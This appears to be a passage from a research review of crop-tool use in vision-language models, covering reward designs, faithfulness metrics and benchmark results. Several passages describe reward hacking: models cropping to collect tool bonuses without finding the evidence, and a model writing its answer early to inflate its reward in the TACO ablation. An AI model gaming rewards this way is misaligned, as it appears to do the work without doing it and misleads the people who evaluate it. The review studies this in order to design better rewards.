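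If the text of a crop call helps by recording where to look, wrong coordinates should lower scores. Shao and colleagues shuffled the coordinates between 3,317 training examples and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on them. Over three seeds and four benchmarks, the model averaged 78.6%, compared with 78.3% when trained with correct coordinates and 77.9% with no coordinates. They conclude that writing a crop command helps the model by making it commit to a region, even if the coordinates are wrong. But the version without coordinates did almost as well, and all the models in this experiment answered directly, so no crop depended on the coordinates.

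A small experiment with a different tool, an image editor, gives more support to the idea that the text of a tool call can carry visual information. Models tried to solve 50 visual jigsaw puzzles by writing instructions to the editor, but received a placeholder instead of the edited picture. The best checkpoint scored 66% when the training instructions described the pieces, which put visual information into words, and 38% when they named only the option and the action. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few puzzles and the best checkpoint was chosen afterwards.

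### Learning to see without zooming

Teaching a model to read small details from the full image can also be the explicit aim. Wei and colleagues, who presented their method at ICML 2026, use crops only to prepare the training data:

1. A program finds objects in a large image and crops those whose box covers less than 10% of it.
2. Qwen3-VL-235B sees only the enlarged crop and writes questions about it.
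3. That model and another large one, GLM-4.5V, each answer every question four times from the crop. A question survives if more than six of the eight answers agree.
4. The program returns to the full image, draws the box on it and adds a note to the question that points to the box. Without this, a question such as "How many balls are there?" could have a different answer in the full image.
5. A smaller model attempts each question four times, and the program discards those it gets right more than twice.

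The student model then trains on the remaining 74,000 questions by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. It never receives a crop, and at test time it has no box either. In the example of the dog in the park, the large models would identify the collar's colour from a close-up, while the student would have to find it in the whole photograph.

| Model | V* (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) | MME-RealWorld, English (%) | Mean (%) |
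|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no tool | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, crop tool | 88.0 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training, no tool | 92.7 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 68.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no tool | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 66.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, crop tool | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training, no tool | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 81.9 |

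Both trained models score higher than their own base models do with a crop tool, and they run about ten times as fast. The method also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V* from 78.5% to 88.5%, about the score that Mini-o3 reaches with repeated crops. If a 4B model can answer 92.7% of V* from a single view of the image, a correct answer on V* is weak evidence that a model needed its crops.

The comparison with the crop tool gives the new method an advantage, because only the models without the tool had the extra training. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the question sets made for DeepEyes and Thyme, and it averaged 80.5% and 80.9% respectively on the four benchmarks. At least three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on questions unrelated to this method, much as Ma and colleagues found when they trained without a tool.

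A more direct test of the crops changes only whether the large models wrote the questions and answers from crops or from full images. Training on 10,000 examples written from crops led to an average of 70.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 66.9% for examples written from full images. About half of that difference comes from ZoomBench, which Wei and colleagues built with the same procedure, but the score on V* also rose, from 84.8% to 91.6%. Drawing the box mattered too, since the average was only 68.0% without it.

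Each of ZoomBench's 845 questions comes with a crop of the relevant region, so the benchmark can measure how much of the benefit of zooming a model has learned to get from the full image alone. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.9% with the full image and 63.1% with the crop, a gap of 25.2 points. After training, it scored 58.1% and 73.4%, which narrowed the gap to 15.3 points but still left a large advantage for the crop. Its score with the crop rose by 10.3 points, about half the 20.2-point gain with the full image, so the model got better at answering the questions as well as at finding small details.

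Later methods supervise every word instead of only the answer. *Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026) describes one called Vision-OPD, in which a single model plays both student and teacher. The student sees the full image and the teacher sees the crop. *Teach with Blinks* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

L = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ D( student(· | I, q, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | I⁺, q, y₍<t₎) ) ],

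where I is the full image, I⁺ the crop, q the question and y the student's own response. At each position t, D measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The student writes the response because, as *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) explains, a student trained on its teacher's text would have to continue from different text when working alone.

*Look Where It Counts* (2026) reports a negative result at pilot scale for a version of this training that discounts poorly grounded responses. Its main positive result came from using crops at test time, with no training.

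Wei and colleagues argue that zooming can be done during training instead of when the model answers, because it usually adds no information. This holds only if the model receives the image at full resolution, as theirs did in training, since training cannot restore detail lost when an image is shrunk. Their training data also centre on single objects, and they say spatial reasoning and questions about several objects are largely untested.

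## Rewarding better crops during training

Wei and colleagues taught models to work without crops. Other groups have kept the crop tool and changed the reward, because they suspect that the usual reward causes the poor crops. An outcome-only reward does not depend on what the crops show, and neither do the tool-call bonuses that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner received in training.

Hou and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They also blame sparse rewards. Every early attempt at a hard question may fail, and a rollout in which the model found the right region but misread it then earns no more than one in which it never looked. Liu and colleagues think the problem probably starts early in training, when the model is still bad at using crops and learns to rely on its reasoning text.

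### What different rewards did to the crops

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the same starting model with each of four rewards. The first covered only the answer and its format. The second added Pixel-Reasoner's "curiosity bonus" for using the tool. The third was their own reward, SCCM, which favours small crops that are enough to answer the question. The fourth was a version of SCCM that ignores crop size. The table shows the results on V*, with GPT-4o as the judge.

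| Reward | Relevance (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Total crop area (% of image) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 20.0 | 28.8 | 15 | 1.43 |
| With curiosity bonus | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8 | 0.99 |
| SCCM | 61.3 | 75.9 | 4 | 1.00 |
| SCCM, ignoring crop size | 25.7 | 58.1 | 199 | 2.00 |

With the curiosity bonus, the model called the tool on almost every question, but its crops were sufficient in only about 15 of 189 rollouts. The bonus lowered sufficiency less on HR-Bench, from 35.2% to 27.0% at 4K and from 26.9% to 21.4% at 8K.

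Two other groups found that models stop cropping when training rewards only correct answers. In Hou and colleagues' work, an accuracy-only reward pushed the model towards reasoning in text alone. In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the number of zooms rose at first and then fell almost to zero, although the model still reached 87.6% on V*. When they rewarded the model for zooming, it zoomed more often but no more accurately, and its answers often got worse.

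The model gives up on writing code partly because it is bad at it at first. When Hou and colleagues skipped the worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, rollouts with code were right less often than direct answers, so the model quickly learned to stop writing code.

### Other possible causes

These experiments show that the reward can change how a model crops. They don't establish that it is the main reason for the poor crops in released models, because similar rewards have had very different results. The curiosity bonus led to a sufficiency of 7.9% on V* in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but the released Pixel-Reasoner, trained with the same kind of bonus, scores 41.0%. DeepEyes, whose bonus also rewards any crop as long as the answer is correct, scores 59.4%. The starting model, the training questions or the length of training must therefore also matter a good deal.

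An answer-only reward does not always make a model stop cropping. The model that Liu and colleagues trained this way still made 1.43 calls per question on V*. They ran only 80 updates, while Hou and colleagues ran 200, so their model might have stopped cropping with more training.

Training questions can matter as much as the reward. When Wang, Wang and colleagues kept their reward for accurate zooms but replaced their filtered questions with unfiltered ones, the share of zooms that hit the marked evidence fell from 87.3% to 47.3%. Many of the unfiltered questions didn't require a close look, so training on them did less to teach the model where to zoom. By contrast, sufficiency on V* hardly changed when Liu and colleagues trained with SCCM on Pixel-Reasoner's questions instead of DeepEyes's (75.1% versus 75.9%).

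A more convincing test would train several copies of a model with each reward on questions the model can't answer from the full photograph. If an outcome-only reward still produced poor crops, easy questions would no longer be a plausible explanation for them.

### Scoring every crop

Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, with a method they call Tool-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO). CodeV starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and crops by writing Python code. It first learned from 333,000 worked examples taken from Thyme's training data, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

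R = λ_acc × r_acc + λ_tool × r_tool,

r_tool = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n) / n.

Here r_acc scores the answer, n is the number of tool calls, and r₁ to r_n are a judge model's scores for what each call returned. The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so the answer matters most. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the returned image, but not the model's code or reasoning. It gives 1 if the image clearly shows at least one object mentioned in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match.

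Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5, and r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a crop of the dog earns 1.5, and one with a crop of grass earns 1.125. An outcome-only reward would give both the same score. If the model crops both the dog and the grass, r_tool is the average of 1 and 0.25, and the total is 1.31. Because r_tool is an average, a model can't collect more reward by making extra crops.

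The crop of grass still receives some reward, however. The formula doesn't define r_tool for a rollout with no calls. If it is zero, an irrelevant crop gets a higher reward than no crop, so TAPO still gives a small bonus for calling the tool.

Hou and colleagues describe these as step-level rewards, but they average the scores into one number before the model learns from them. Every step in a rollout therefore gets the same credit, as in ordinary GRPO. A bad crop in an otherwise good rollout becomes more probable, and the model learns to avoid it only by comparison with rollouts that don't contain it.

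A judge that accepts any visible object might encourage very large crops. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues rely partly on the worked examples, which rarely contain such crops, and on instructing the judge to consider whether the relevant object is the main content of the crop. However, the judge prompt in their supplement doesn't include that instruction. On questions that don't require a visual search, they keep the tool score near zero and penalise only clear misuse, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that do nothing.

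### Why sufficiency needs a limit on size

Liu and colleagues reward crops that contain enough information to answer the question. Their method, the Sufficient-Component Cause Model (SCCM), takes its name from an idea in epidemiology, where a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together produce an outcome. Similarly, a crop should show enough to answer the question and as little else as possible.

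The reward has three parts, for accuracy, format and the crops:

R = r_acc + r_format + 0.5 × r_s × r_m.

The sufficiency score r_s is 1 if a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The size score r_m is the number of image tokens in the crops, averaged across the question's rollouts, divided by the number in this rollout's crops, up to a maximum of 2.

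Imagine four rollouts for the question about the dog's collar, each with one crop:

| Crop | Image tokens | r_s | r_m | Crop reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collar | 100 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| The dog and fountain | 300 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| The whole photograph | 3,500 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| A patch of grass | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The average crop is 1,000 tokens. Because r_m is capped at 2, all crops smaller than 500 tokens get the same size score, and the model gains nothing by shrinking them further. Multiplying the two scores means the crop of grass gets no reward for being small.

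Without r_m, a crop of the whole photograph would receive the same reward as a crop of the collar, and it would be safer because it can't miss the dog. In the experiment that ignored crop size, the model made two calls per question with a total crop area of 199% of the image, so it was returning nearly the entire photograph each time.

Penalising crop size makes sense when the evidence is one small object, but it can hurt when the model needs to see how several things are related. On HR-Bench questions that combine several elements, "crops" of the full photograph were sufficient for 61.3% of rollouts at 4K and 58.0% at 8K, compared with 32.3% and 24.2% for SCCM's smaller crops. On single-object questions, the smaller crops did better by about 15 points at both resolutions.

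### More relevant crops

CodeV's crops were relevant more often than those of the earlier models. The table gives the rates that Hou and colleagues measured.

| Benchmark | CodeV accuracy (%) | CodeV faithful and correct (% of all questions) | CodeV faithful (% of correct answers) | DeepEyes faithful (% of correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 84.8 | 68.0 | 80 | 59 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 76.1 | 33.5 | 44 | 34 |
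| HR-Bench 8K | 71.3 | 13.3 | 19 | 10 |

CodeV and DeepEyes have the same accuracy on V*, so CodeV's higher rate doesn't come from answering more questions correctly. On HR-Bench, CodeV's advantage may come partly from making more crops. It most often makes two tool calls on those images, while DeepEyes usually makes one, and each extra crop is another chance to pass. Even so, four in five of CodeV's correct answers on HR-Bench 8K came without a relevant crop.

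The SCCM model also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Liu and colleagues compare it mainly with Pixel-Reasoner, whose worked examples and crop tool they reused. These are the results on V*:

| Measure | Pixel-Reasoner | SCCM model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions (%) | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Relevance, GPT-4o (%) | 26.2 | 61.3 |
| Relevance, human annotators (%) | 37.2 | 69.6 |
| Sufficiency, GPT-4o (%) | 41.0 | 75.9 |
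| Sufficiency, human annotators (%) | 43.7 | 71.7 |
| Visual effect (points) | −1.64 | −3.66 |
| Textual effect (points) | −8.20 | −17.80 |

The human annotators confirmed the large improvement in the crops, most of which came from questions about one object. On those questions, they judged the SCCM model's crops sufficient in 93.9% of rollouts, compared with 52.3% for Pixel-Reasoner. On questions relating two objects, the figures were 38.2% and 30.6%, a difference of about seven rollouts. GPT-4o judged the SCCM model's crops sufficient more often than the annotators did on these two-object questions, in 55.3% of rollouts.

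### Little change in causal use

Better crops have not made the models' answers depend much more on them. Hou and colleagues corrupted CodeV's crops on V* in the same four ways as for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and recorded how often its behaviour changed:

| Corruption | Reasoning changed (%) | Later tool calls changed (%) | Answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 85.9 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
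| Noise | 90.1 | 50.8 | 8.0 |
| Random crop | 82.7 | 44.5 | 8.9 |
| Removed | 79.2 | 24.1 | 8.4 |

CodeV usually wrote different reasoning after a corrupted crop and often made different tool calls, while DeepEyes rarely did either. But CodeV's answer changed on only 8% to 10% of questions, compared with about 5% to 6% for DeepEyes. The difference is four to eight questions in each test, which could easily be chance.

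CodeV gave about 130 answers on V* that were correct and came with a relevant crop. Corrupting the crops changed at most about 18 answers in any test. Even if all 18 were among those 130, the model would have given the same answer to the other 112 (86%) without the real crop. Hou and colleagues found in its rollouts that it often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. They conclude that CodeV relies on its tool's output. The evidence for this is weak for its answers but fairly good for its reasoning and its choice of calls, though they report no control run in which the tool returned the real crop a second time.

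The SCCM model's visual effect on V* is statistically significant (p = 0.016), unlike the effects for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, but it is small: seven of 191 answers changed, all from right to wrong. Its effects on HR-Bench 4K (0.63 points) and HR-Bench 8K (1.66 points) are not significant.

Even this small increase may reflect only the larger number of good crops. By GPT-4o's count, Pixel-Reasoner had sufficient crops in 75 V* rollouts, and wrong crops turned four of its correct answers into wrong ones. The SCCM model had sufficient crops in 145 rollouts, and seven of its correct answers became wrong. These changes affected at most 5.3% of the rollouts with sufficient crops for Pixel-Reasoner and at most 4.8% for the SCCM model. These numbers give no evidence that the SCCM model relied more on a good crop when it had one.

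Its dependence on text grew much more. Inserting an error into the reasoning lowered its V* accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner. The model may have learned to describe the crop and then answer from its own description. If so, the visual effect understates the crop's contribution, because the test leaves that description in place. This objection doesn't apply to CodeV, which could rewrite its reasoning after seeing the corrupted crop.

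The reward formulas may explain why causal use hardly grew. TAPO and SCCM score the answer and the crop separately, and neither has a term for whether the answer depends on the crop. A model can read the collar's colour from the full photograph, still make a perfect crop of the collar, and receive the full reward. Many V* questions allow this. Training for better crops therefore makes a rollout easier for a person to check, because the crop is more likely to show the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the model used that evidence.

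### Rewards that resemble the tests

A model trained on a score usually improves on that score, and both methods use rewards that closely resemble the tests. TAPO's judge and the judge that measures the faithful tool-use rate both check for at least one object mentioned in the question. SCCM's reward and its sufficiency test both depend on whether a judge can answer from the crops alone. In each case, the training and test judges are different models, with GPT-4o used only for testing, but their criteria are nearly the same.

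The resemblance is less worrying for SCCM because relevance rose even though Liu and colleagues didn't reward it directly, and the human annotators agreed that the crops had improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave the SCCM model the highest sufficiency score on V*, 70.2%, compared with 55.3% for DeepEyes and 45.9% for Pixel-Reasoner. Hou and colleagues report no comparable check of CodeV by people or against hand-drawn boxes, and TAPO may have trained the model to satisfy a lenient judge.

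It is also unclear how much of CodeV's higher faithful tool-use rate comes from TAPO. Hou and colleagues trained versions with different rewards from the same set of worked examples, but they report only accuracy for them:

| Reward | V* (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) | MMMU (%) | MathVision-Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 82.7 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 52.8 | 27.3 |
| With a consistency reward | 83.2 | 74.4 | 67.9 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
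| TAPO, GPT-5-nano as judge | 84.3 | 74.8 | 71.1 | 56.7 | 23.7 |
| TAPO, Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge | 84.8 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 59.3 | 33.6 |

The worked examples already teach the model to make small, localised crops, so they may account for much of the improvement in relevance. Measuring the faithful tool-use rate of the version rewarded only for accuracy would show whether they do.

Better crops are also unlikely to explain most of the gain in accuracy. Compared with the accuracy-only reward, TAPO raised accuracy on V* by 2.1 points, or four questions. The gains were larger on MMMU, a test of university-level subjects (6.5 points), and MathVision-Mini, a set of maths problems (6.3 points), where questions seldom depend on finding a small object. The MathVision result is also fragile, since changing the judge lowered it by almost 10 points.

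### Comparing crops with marked boxes

A reward can do without a judge if the training data include a box around the evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues use such boxes in a method called Visual Rationale Learning. They measure how well the model's box matches the marked one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The reward for one crop is

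R = R_base × sign(u − h₀) + η × ⌊max(0, u − h₀) / Δh⌋,

where u is the ratio and h₀ is the value needed to pass. A crop that passes earns R_base and one that fails loses the same amount. Each further improvement of Δh earns a bonus of η. The method averages these rewards over the rollout's crops and subtracts a penalty for making too many. It needs no separate limit on size, because a crop of the whole photograph has a ratio close to zero when the marked box is small.

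Unlike TAPO, this method also gives individual crops different credit. In a rollout that did better than average, accurate crops get extra credit and inaccurate ones get less. In a rollout that did worse, inaccurate crops get a larger share of the penalty. With this adjustment, 87.3% of zooms on V* hit the evidence, compared with 78.2% without it and 28.2% for the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

In their final method, Wang, Wang and colleagues start with a low pass mark and raise it as the model improves. When they fixed it at 0.5, nearly every early zoom failed, and the model went back to answering without zooming. At 0.2, loosely placed boxes passed, and only 75.5% of zooms hit the evidence.

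The effect on answers was again much smaller. Without a reward for accurate zooms, the model stopped zooming and scored 87.6% on V*. The full method scored 90.4%, only about five more correct answers. So most of the full method's accurate zooms must have accompanied answers that a model trained without the zoom reward could also give.

The main practical drawback is the need for boxes. Wang, Wang and colleagues collected about 200,000 samples, used a detector and other models to mark and check the evidence, and kept only 8,000. Hou and colleagues chose a judge for TAPO partly to avoid this work and partly because some tasks have no suitable box.

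### Rewarding dependence on the evidence

Three other methods try to reward a model for using visual evidence as well as finding it. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, do this by hiding the evidence. Their model writes box coordinates as part of its response instead of calling a crop tool. Each training image comes in three versions:

- With the original image, the model earns a reward for the correct answer and for boxes that match the evidence.
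- With the evidence masked, it earns a reward for answering "unknown" and a penalty for anything else. The penalty is largest for the correct answer, since the model could only have guessed it.
- With irrelevant areas masked, the correct answer earns the reward again. This stops the model from answering "unknown" whenever it notices a mask.

In the park example, if a black rectangle covered the collar, the model would be penalized more for answering "blue" than for answering "red". This comes closer to rewarding causal use than TAPO or SCCM, because the answer has to change when the evidence disappears. But that evidence is part of the original photograph. Rewarding dependence on a returned crop in the same way would require a photograph too coarse for the model to answer from it alone.

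Xu and colleagues tested the model on 1,500 questions with hand-marked evidence:

| Measure | DeepEyes (%) | DeFacto (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, wrong evidence | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Wrong answer, wrong evidence | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Wrong answer, right evidence | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| "Unknown" when the evidence is masked | 33.1 | 64.1 |
| "Unknown" when the image is replaced | 40.3 | 61.4 |

The failure categories don't cover every mistake. For DeFacto, they include wrong answers on 22.8% of questions, but its overall accuracy of 60.8% implies that 39.2% were wrong. The comparison of "unknown" answers also favours DeFacto, which was trained to give them. Even so, the model did nearly as well with a replaced image as with a masked one, so it didn't simply learn to recognise masks. It still gave an answer more than a third of the time when the evidence was removed.

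In the ablation, a version trained with rewards for only the answer and format scored 20.9 on a measure that combines accurate boxes with correct answers, and the full method scored 35.5. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.8%. The full method adds both the reward for matching boxes and the one for answering "unknown", so the experiment can't separate their effects.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) also uses no crop tool and works with attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input as it writes. Training first teaches the model to direct the attention of a special token to the marked evidence before it starts reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a program runs the model's response again with the evidence masked and measures how much the probabilities change at each word:

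D_t = KL(p_t ‖ p̃_t).

Here p_t and p̃_t are the model's probabilities for the next token with the original and the masked image, and KL measures how much they differ. A large D_t means the evidence mattered at that token. The model receives an extra reward if its answer is correct and its attention to the image at those tokens is more than twice its attention to the image at other tokens.

The 7B model averaged 51.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% after ordinary GRPO on the same amount of data. The attention reward accounted for 2.1 points of the difference. Gemini 3 Flash also judged how the models used facts from the image in 788 responses to geometry and other maths problems. It found that the trained model correctly used 66.7% of the facts it had correctly stated, up from 63.3% for the base model, but stated only 61.3% of the relevant facts, down from 65.2%. The share of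 all relevant facts that the model both stated and used, which is the product of these two rates, stayed at about 41%. Accuracy on these problems rose from 26.5% to 45.1%, so most of that gain must have come from something else.

*TACO* rewards the change in the model's answer between the start and the end of its tool use. The answer checker gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The value of the tool use is

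Δ = r(answer after the tool) − r(answer before the tool).

The method uses Δ to decide which parts of a rollout receive credit or blame for the final answer:

| Before the tool | After the tool | What receives credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The whole rollout receives credit |
| Right | Wrong | The call and later reasoning receive blame |
| Right | Right | Only the reasoning before the call receives credit |
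| Wrong | Wrong | Only the reasoning before the call receives blame |

A crop that merely accompanies a correct answer therefore earns no direct credit. The last row avoids discouraging the model from trying the tool when it needs help on hard questions. Taking the difference also removes an easy way to cheat. When the developers rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, the model learned to write its answer early, and its reward rose quickly before levelling off. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with that version and 72.0% with the full method.

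TACO's 7B model scored 89.6% on V* and 81.6% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 84.8% and 71.3% for CodeV. It took 2.3 seconds per V* question, compared with 3.4 for CodeV, which suggests that it made fewer unnecessary calls. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the base model, TACO raised V* accuracy from 86.4% to 92.9%.

Of these rewards, TACO's comes closest to rewarding a crop for changing the answer. But Δ also includes the effect of the code and of any reasoning after the call, so the tool gets the credit even if the model corrects itself simply by thinking for longer. The reported results cover accuracy and speed, which don't show whether the model's crops contain the right evidence or whether its answers would change if the crops lacked it.

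## Tool use and accuracy across questions and models

Rewarding models for better crops has improved their crops much more than their answers. Models that crop better might still be more accurate overall, and a model might be most accurate on the questions where it crops well. Most of the evidence on this is observational, so a correlation could be due to differences in the models' training or the questions' difficulty.

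### Comparing models

Hou and colleagues measured the accuracy and faithful rate of four 7B models. The faithful rate is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with at least one relevant crop. On V*, DeepEyes and CodeV both had an accuracy of 84.8%, but the faithful rate was 49.7% for DeepEyes and 68.0% for CodeV, a difference of about 35 questions. Thyme, which rarely crops, had an accuracy of 82.7% and a faithful rate of 7.0%. On HR-Bench 4K, Thyme had the highest accuracy of the four models (76.8%) and the lowest faithful rate (1.0%).

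Four models are too few to establish a relation or rule one out. Their accuracy on V* ranges only from 79.6% to 84.8%, a difference of ten questions, and sampling error could move each score by about five points.

Liu and colleagues plotted relevance and sufficiency against accuracy for DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and the models they had trained with different rewards and questions. Each point represented one model on one type of question, and they counted accuracy only for rollouts with a crop. They found no consistent monotonic relation between either faithfulness score and accuracy. Relevance and accuracy sometimes rose together, and the pattern for sufficiency was even less stable.

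The table gives published scores for three of the models. Each cell lists sufficiency, as a percentage of rollouts with a crop, then accuracy, as a percentage of all questions.

| Questions | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | SCCM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*, one object | 85.4 / 90.4 | 45.0 / 88.7 | 89.6 / 93.9 |
| V*, two objects | 19.4 / 86.8 | 34.7 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 86.8 |
| HR-Bench 4K, one object | 62.5 / 86.8 | 48.4 / 83.5 | 70.5 / 86.0 |
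| HR-Bench 4K, several elements | 25.8 / 65.8 | 33.3 / 60.0 | 32.3 / 59.0 |
| HR-Bench 8K, one object | 35.4 / 85.5 | 40.6 / 86.3 | 65.0 / 86.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K, several elements | 16.3 / 56.0 | 26.3 / 53.5 | 24.2 / 56.0 |

On the one-object questions in HR-Bench 8K, the SCCM model's crops were sufficient almost twice as often as DeepEyes's, but the SCCM model was only one point more accurate. On the questions about several elements in HR-Bench 4K, DeepEyes's crops were sufficient least often, but it had the highest accuracy.

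Across all 18 pairs, sufficiency and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.70. Most of this correlation comes from the type of question, because both scores are higher on questions about one object. Within a row, where the questions are the same, the correlation mostly disappears.

We would expect a weak relation on these benchmarks, because better crops can't raise accuracy on the many questions that models already answer from the full photograph. The relation should be stronger on questions that models can't answer without a closer look, but neither group tested many of those.

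### Comparing rollouts of one model

Li and colleagues checked crops against hand-drawn boxes and showed that, within a single model, good crops tend to accompany correct answers. This is consistent with the weak relation between models, because an object that is hard to find may also be hard to recognise.

The number of calls is a cruder measure because it ignores what the crops show. Hou and colleagues grouped CodeV's rollouts by the number of tool calls. One call was most common on V* and two on HR-Bench. On HR-Bench 8K, the model answered 46.1% of all questions correctly after exactly two calls, which was about 65% of its correct answers. On all three benchmarks, rollouts without a call were less accurate than those with one or two, and further calls brought no clear gain.

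The finding about further calls rests on very little data. At most 1% of rollouts had three or more calls, which is about two questions on V* and eight on each version of HR-Bench. That is too few to show whether CodeV would benefit from a longer search.

Even with more data, the comparison would not show the effect of an extra call, because the model decides when to make one. Suppose a second crop raises accuracy from 85% to 90% on easy questions and from 40% to 50% on hard ones. If the model makes a second crop on 20 of 100 easy questions and 80 of 100 hard ones, its accuracy will be 76% on questions with one crop and 58% on questions with two.

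| Rollouts | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 80, at 85% | 20, at 40% | 76 of 100 |
| Two calls | 20, at 90% | 80, at 50% | 58 of 100 |

The rollouts with two calls are 18 points less accurate, although the second crop helped on every kind of question. The bias can also make cropping look more helpful than it is. If a model skips the tool mainly on charts that are hard for it, rollouts without a call will be less accurate even if cropping would not have helped.

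Comparing several rollouts of the same question would control for question difficulty but not for luck within a rollout, since a model that misses the object on its first try has more reason to call again. Changing the number of calls allowed gives better evidence. When Lai and colleagues raised Mini-o3's turn limit on the same questions, accuracy rose, so longer searches seem to help that model.

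### CodeV's gains in mathematics

CodeV's largest improvement over its base model was in mathematics, where its score on MathVision-Mini rose 12.2 points, from 21.4% to 33.6%. Its score on V*, a visual search benchmark, rose 9.8 points. Hou and colleagues present the results in mathematics and reasoning as evidence that the abilities TAPO trains transfer more broadly.

The CodeV paper's own ablation suggests that most of the gain does not come from tool use. A version trained with reinforcement learning alone soon reasoned almost entirely in text, yet it gained 8.5 points on MathVision-Mini, compared with 12.2 for CodeV. The published percentages fit a test of 304 questions, so the 3.7-point difference is about 11 answers. On MMMU, both models scored 59.3%.

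| Benchmarks | Base model (%) | Reinforcement learning only (%) | CodeV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision-Mini | 21.4 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| MathVerse-Mini | 45.5 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| MMMU | 55.2 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Average, reasoning | 49.7 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| Average, perception | 62.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 |

CodeV's tool could explain some of the remaining difference, but not necessarily through cropping. The model can also calculate with its Python tool, and TAPO's reward for relevant crops hardly applied to most of the mathematics. Hou and colleagues measured faithfulness only on V* and HR-Bench, so there is no rate of faithful tool use to compare with the mathematics scores.

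### VisualToolBench and the models of 2025

Most of these results come from 7B models. The largest comparison of proprietary models is Scale AI's VisualToolBench. In *Beyond Seeing*, Guo, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on the benchmark's 1,204 tasks, which cover science and engineering, medicine, finance, sports and general topics. About half of the tasks take a single turn and the rest take several. People with relevant expertise wrote the tasks so that the necessary details are hard to see without editing the image.

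In one task, the user asks for the price of a gluten-free 14-inch pizza with one topping, based on a photograph of a menu. The model has to add $13 for the pizza and $3 for the crust, which are listed in different parts of the menu. Gemini 2.5 Pro processed the image and used a calculator, but it misread the pizza price as $14 and answered $17.

Models have six tools, including a calculator, web search and a Python tool for cropping, rotating or editing images in other ways. They can make up to 20 calls per task, although the human solutions usually need fewer than five. OpenAI's o4-mini grades each response against a list of weighted criteria, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion weighted 4 or 5 out of 5. On a sample, o4-mini's verdicts matched human graders' verdicts 88% of the time.

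| Model | Pass rate (%) | Total tool calls | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 18.7 | 13,429 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 17.0 | 10,212 | 8.5 |
| o3 | 13.7 | 16,116 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8 | 3,366 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6 | 7,247 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.5 | 535 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 | 110 | 0.1 |

Of the 16 models, those that called tools more often generally did better, and Guo, Tyagi and colleagues describe consistent tool use as a key driver of success. But there are large exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made more than 13 times as many calls as GPT-4.1 and passed almost the same share of tasks. The models that call tools often also tend to be newer and better at reasoning, so they might have done better even without tools.

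Scale emphasises that o3 made 16,116 tool calls and scored lower than GPT-5, which made 10,212. So a high call count doesn't guarantee a good score, but three details complicate the usual conclusion that GPT-5 used its tools more efficiently.

In the single-turn tasks, about 86% of both models' calls ran without an error, but in the conversations only 37% of o3's and 35% of GPT-5's did. At those rates, about 8,900 of o3's calls and 5,600 of GPT-5's returned a result. But GPT-5 often put several image operations into one call, and it made more image edits than o3 in total.

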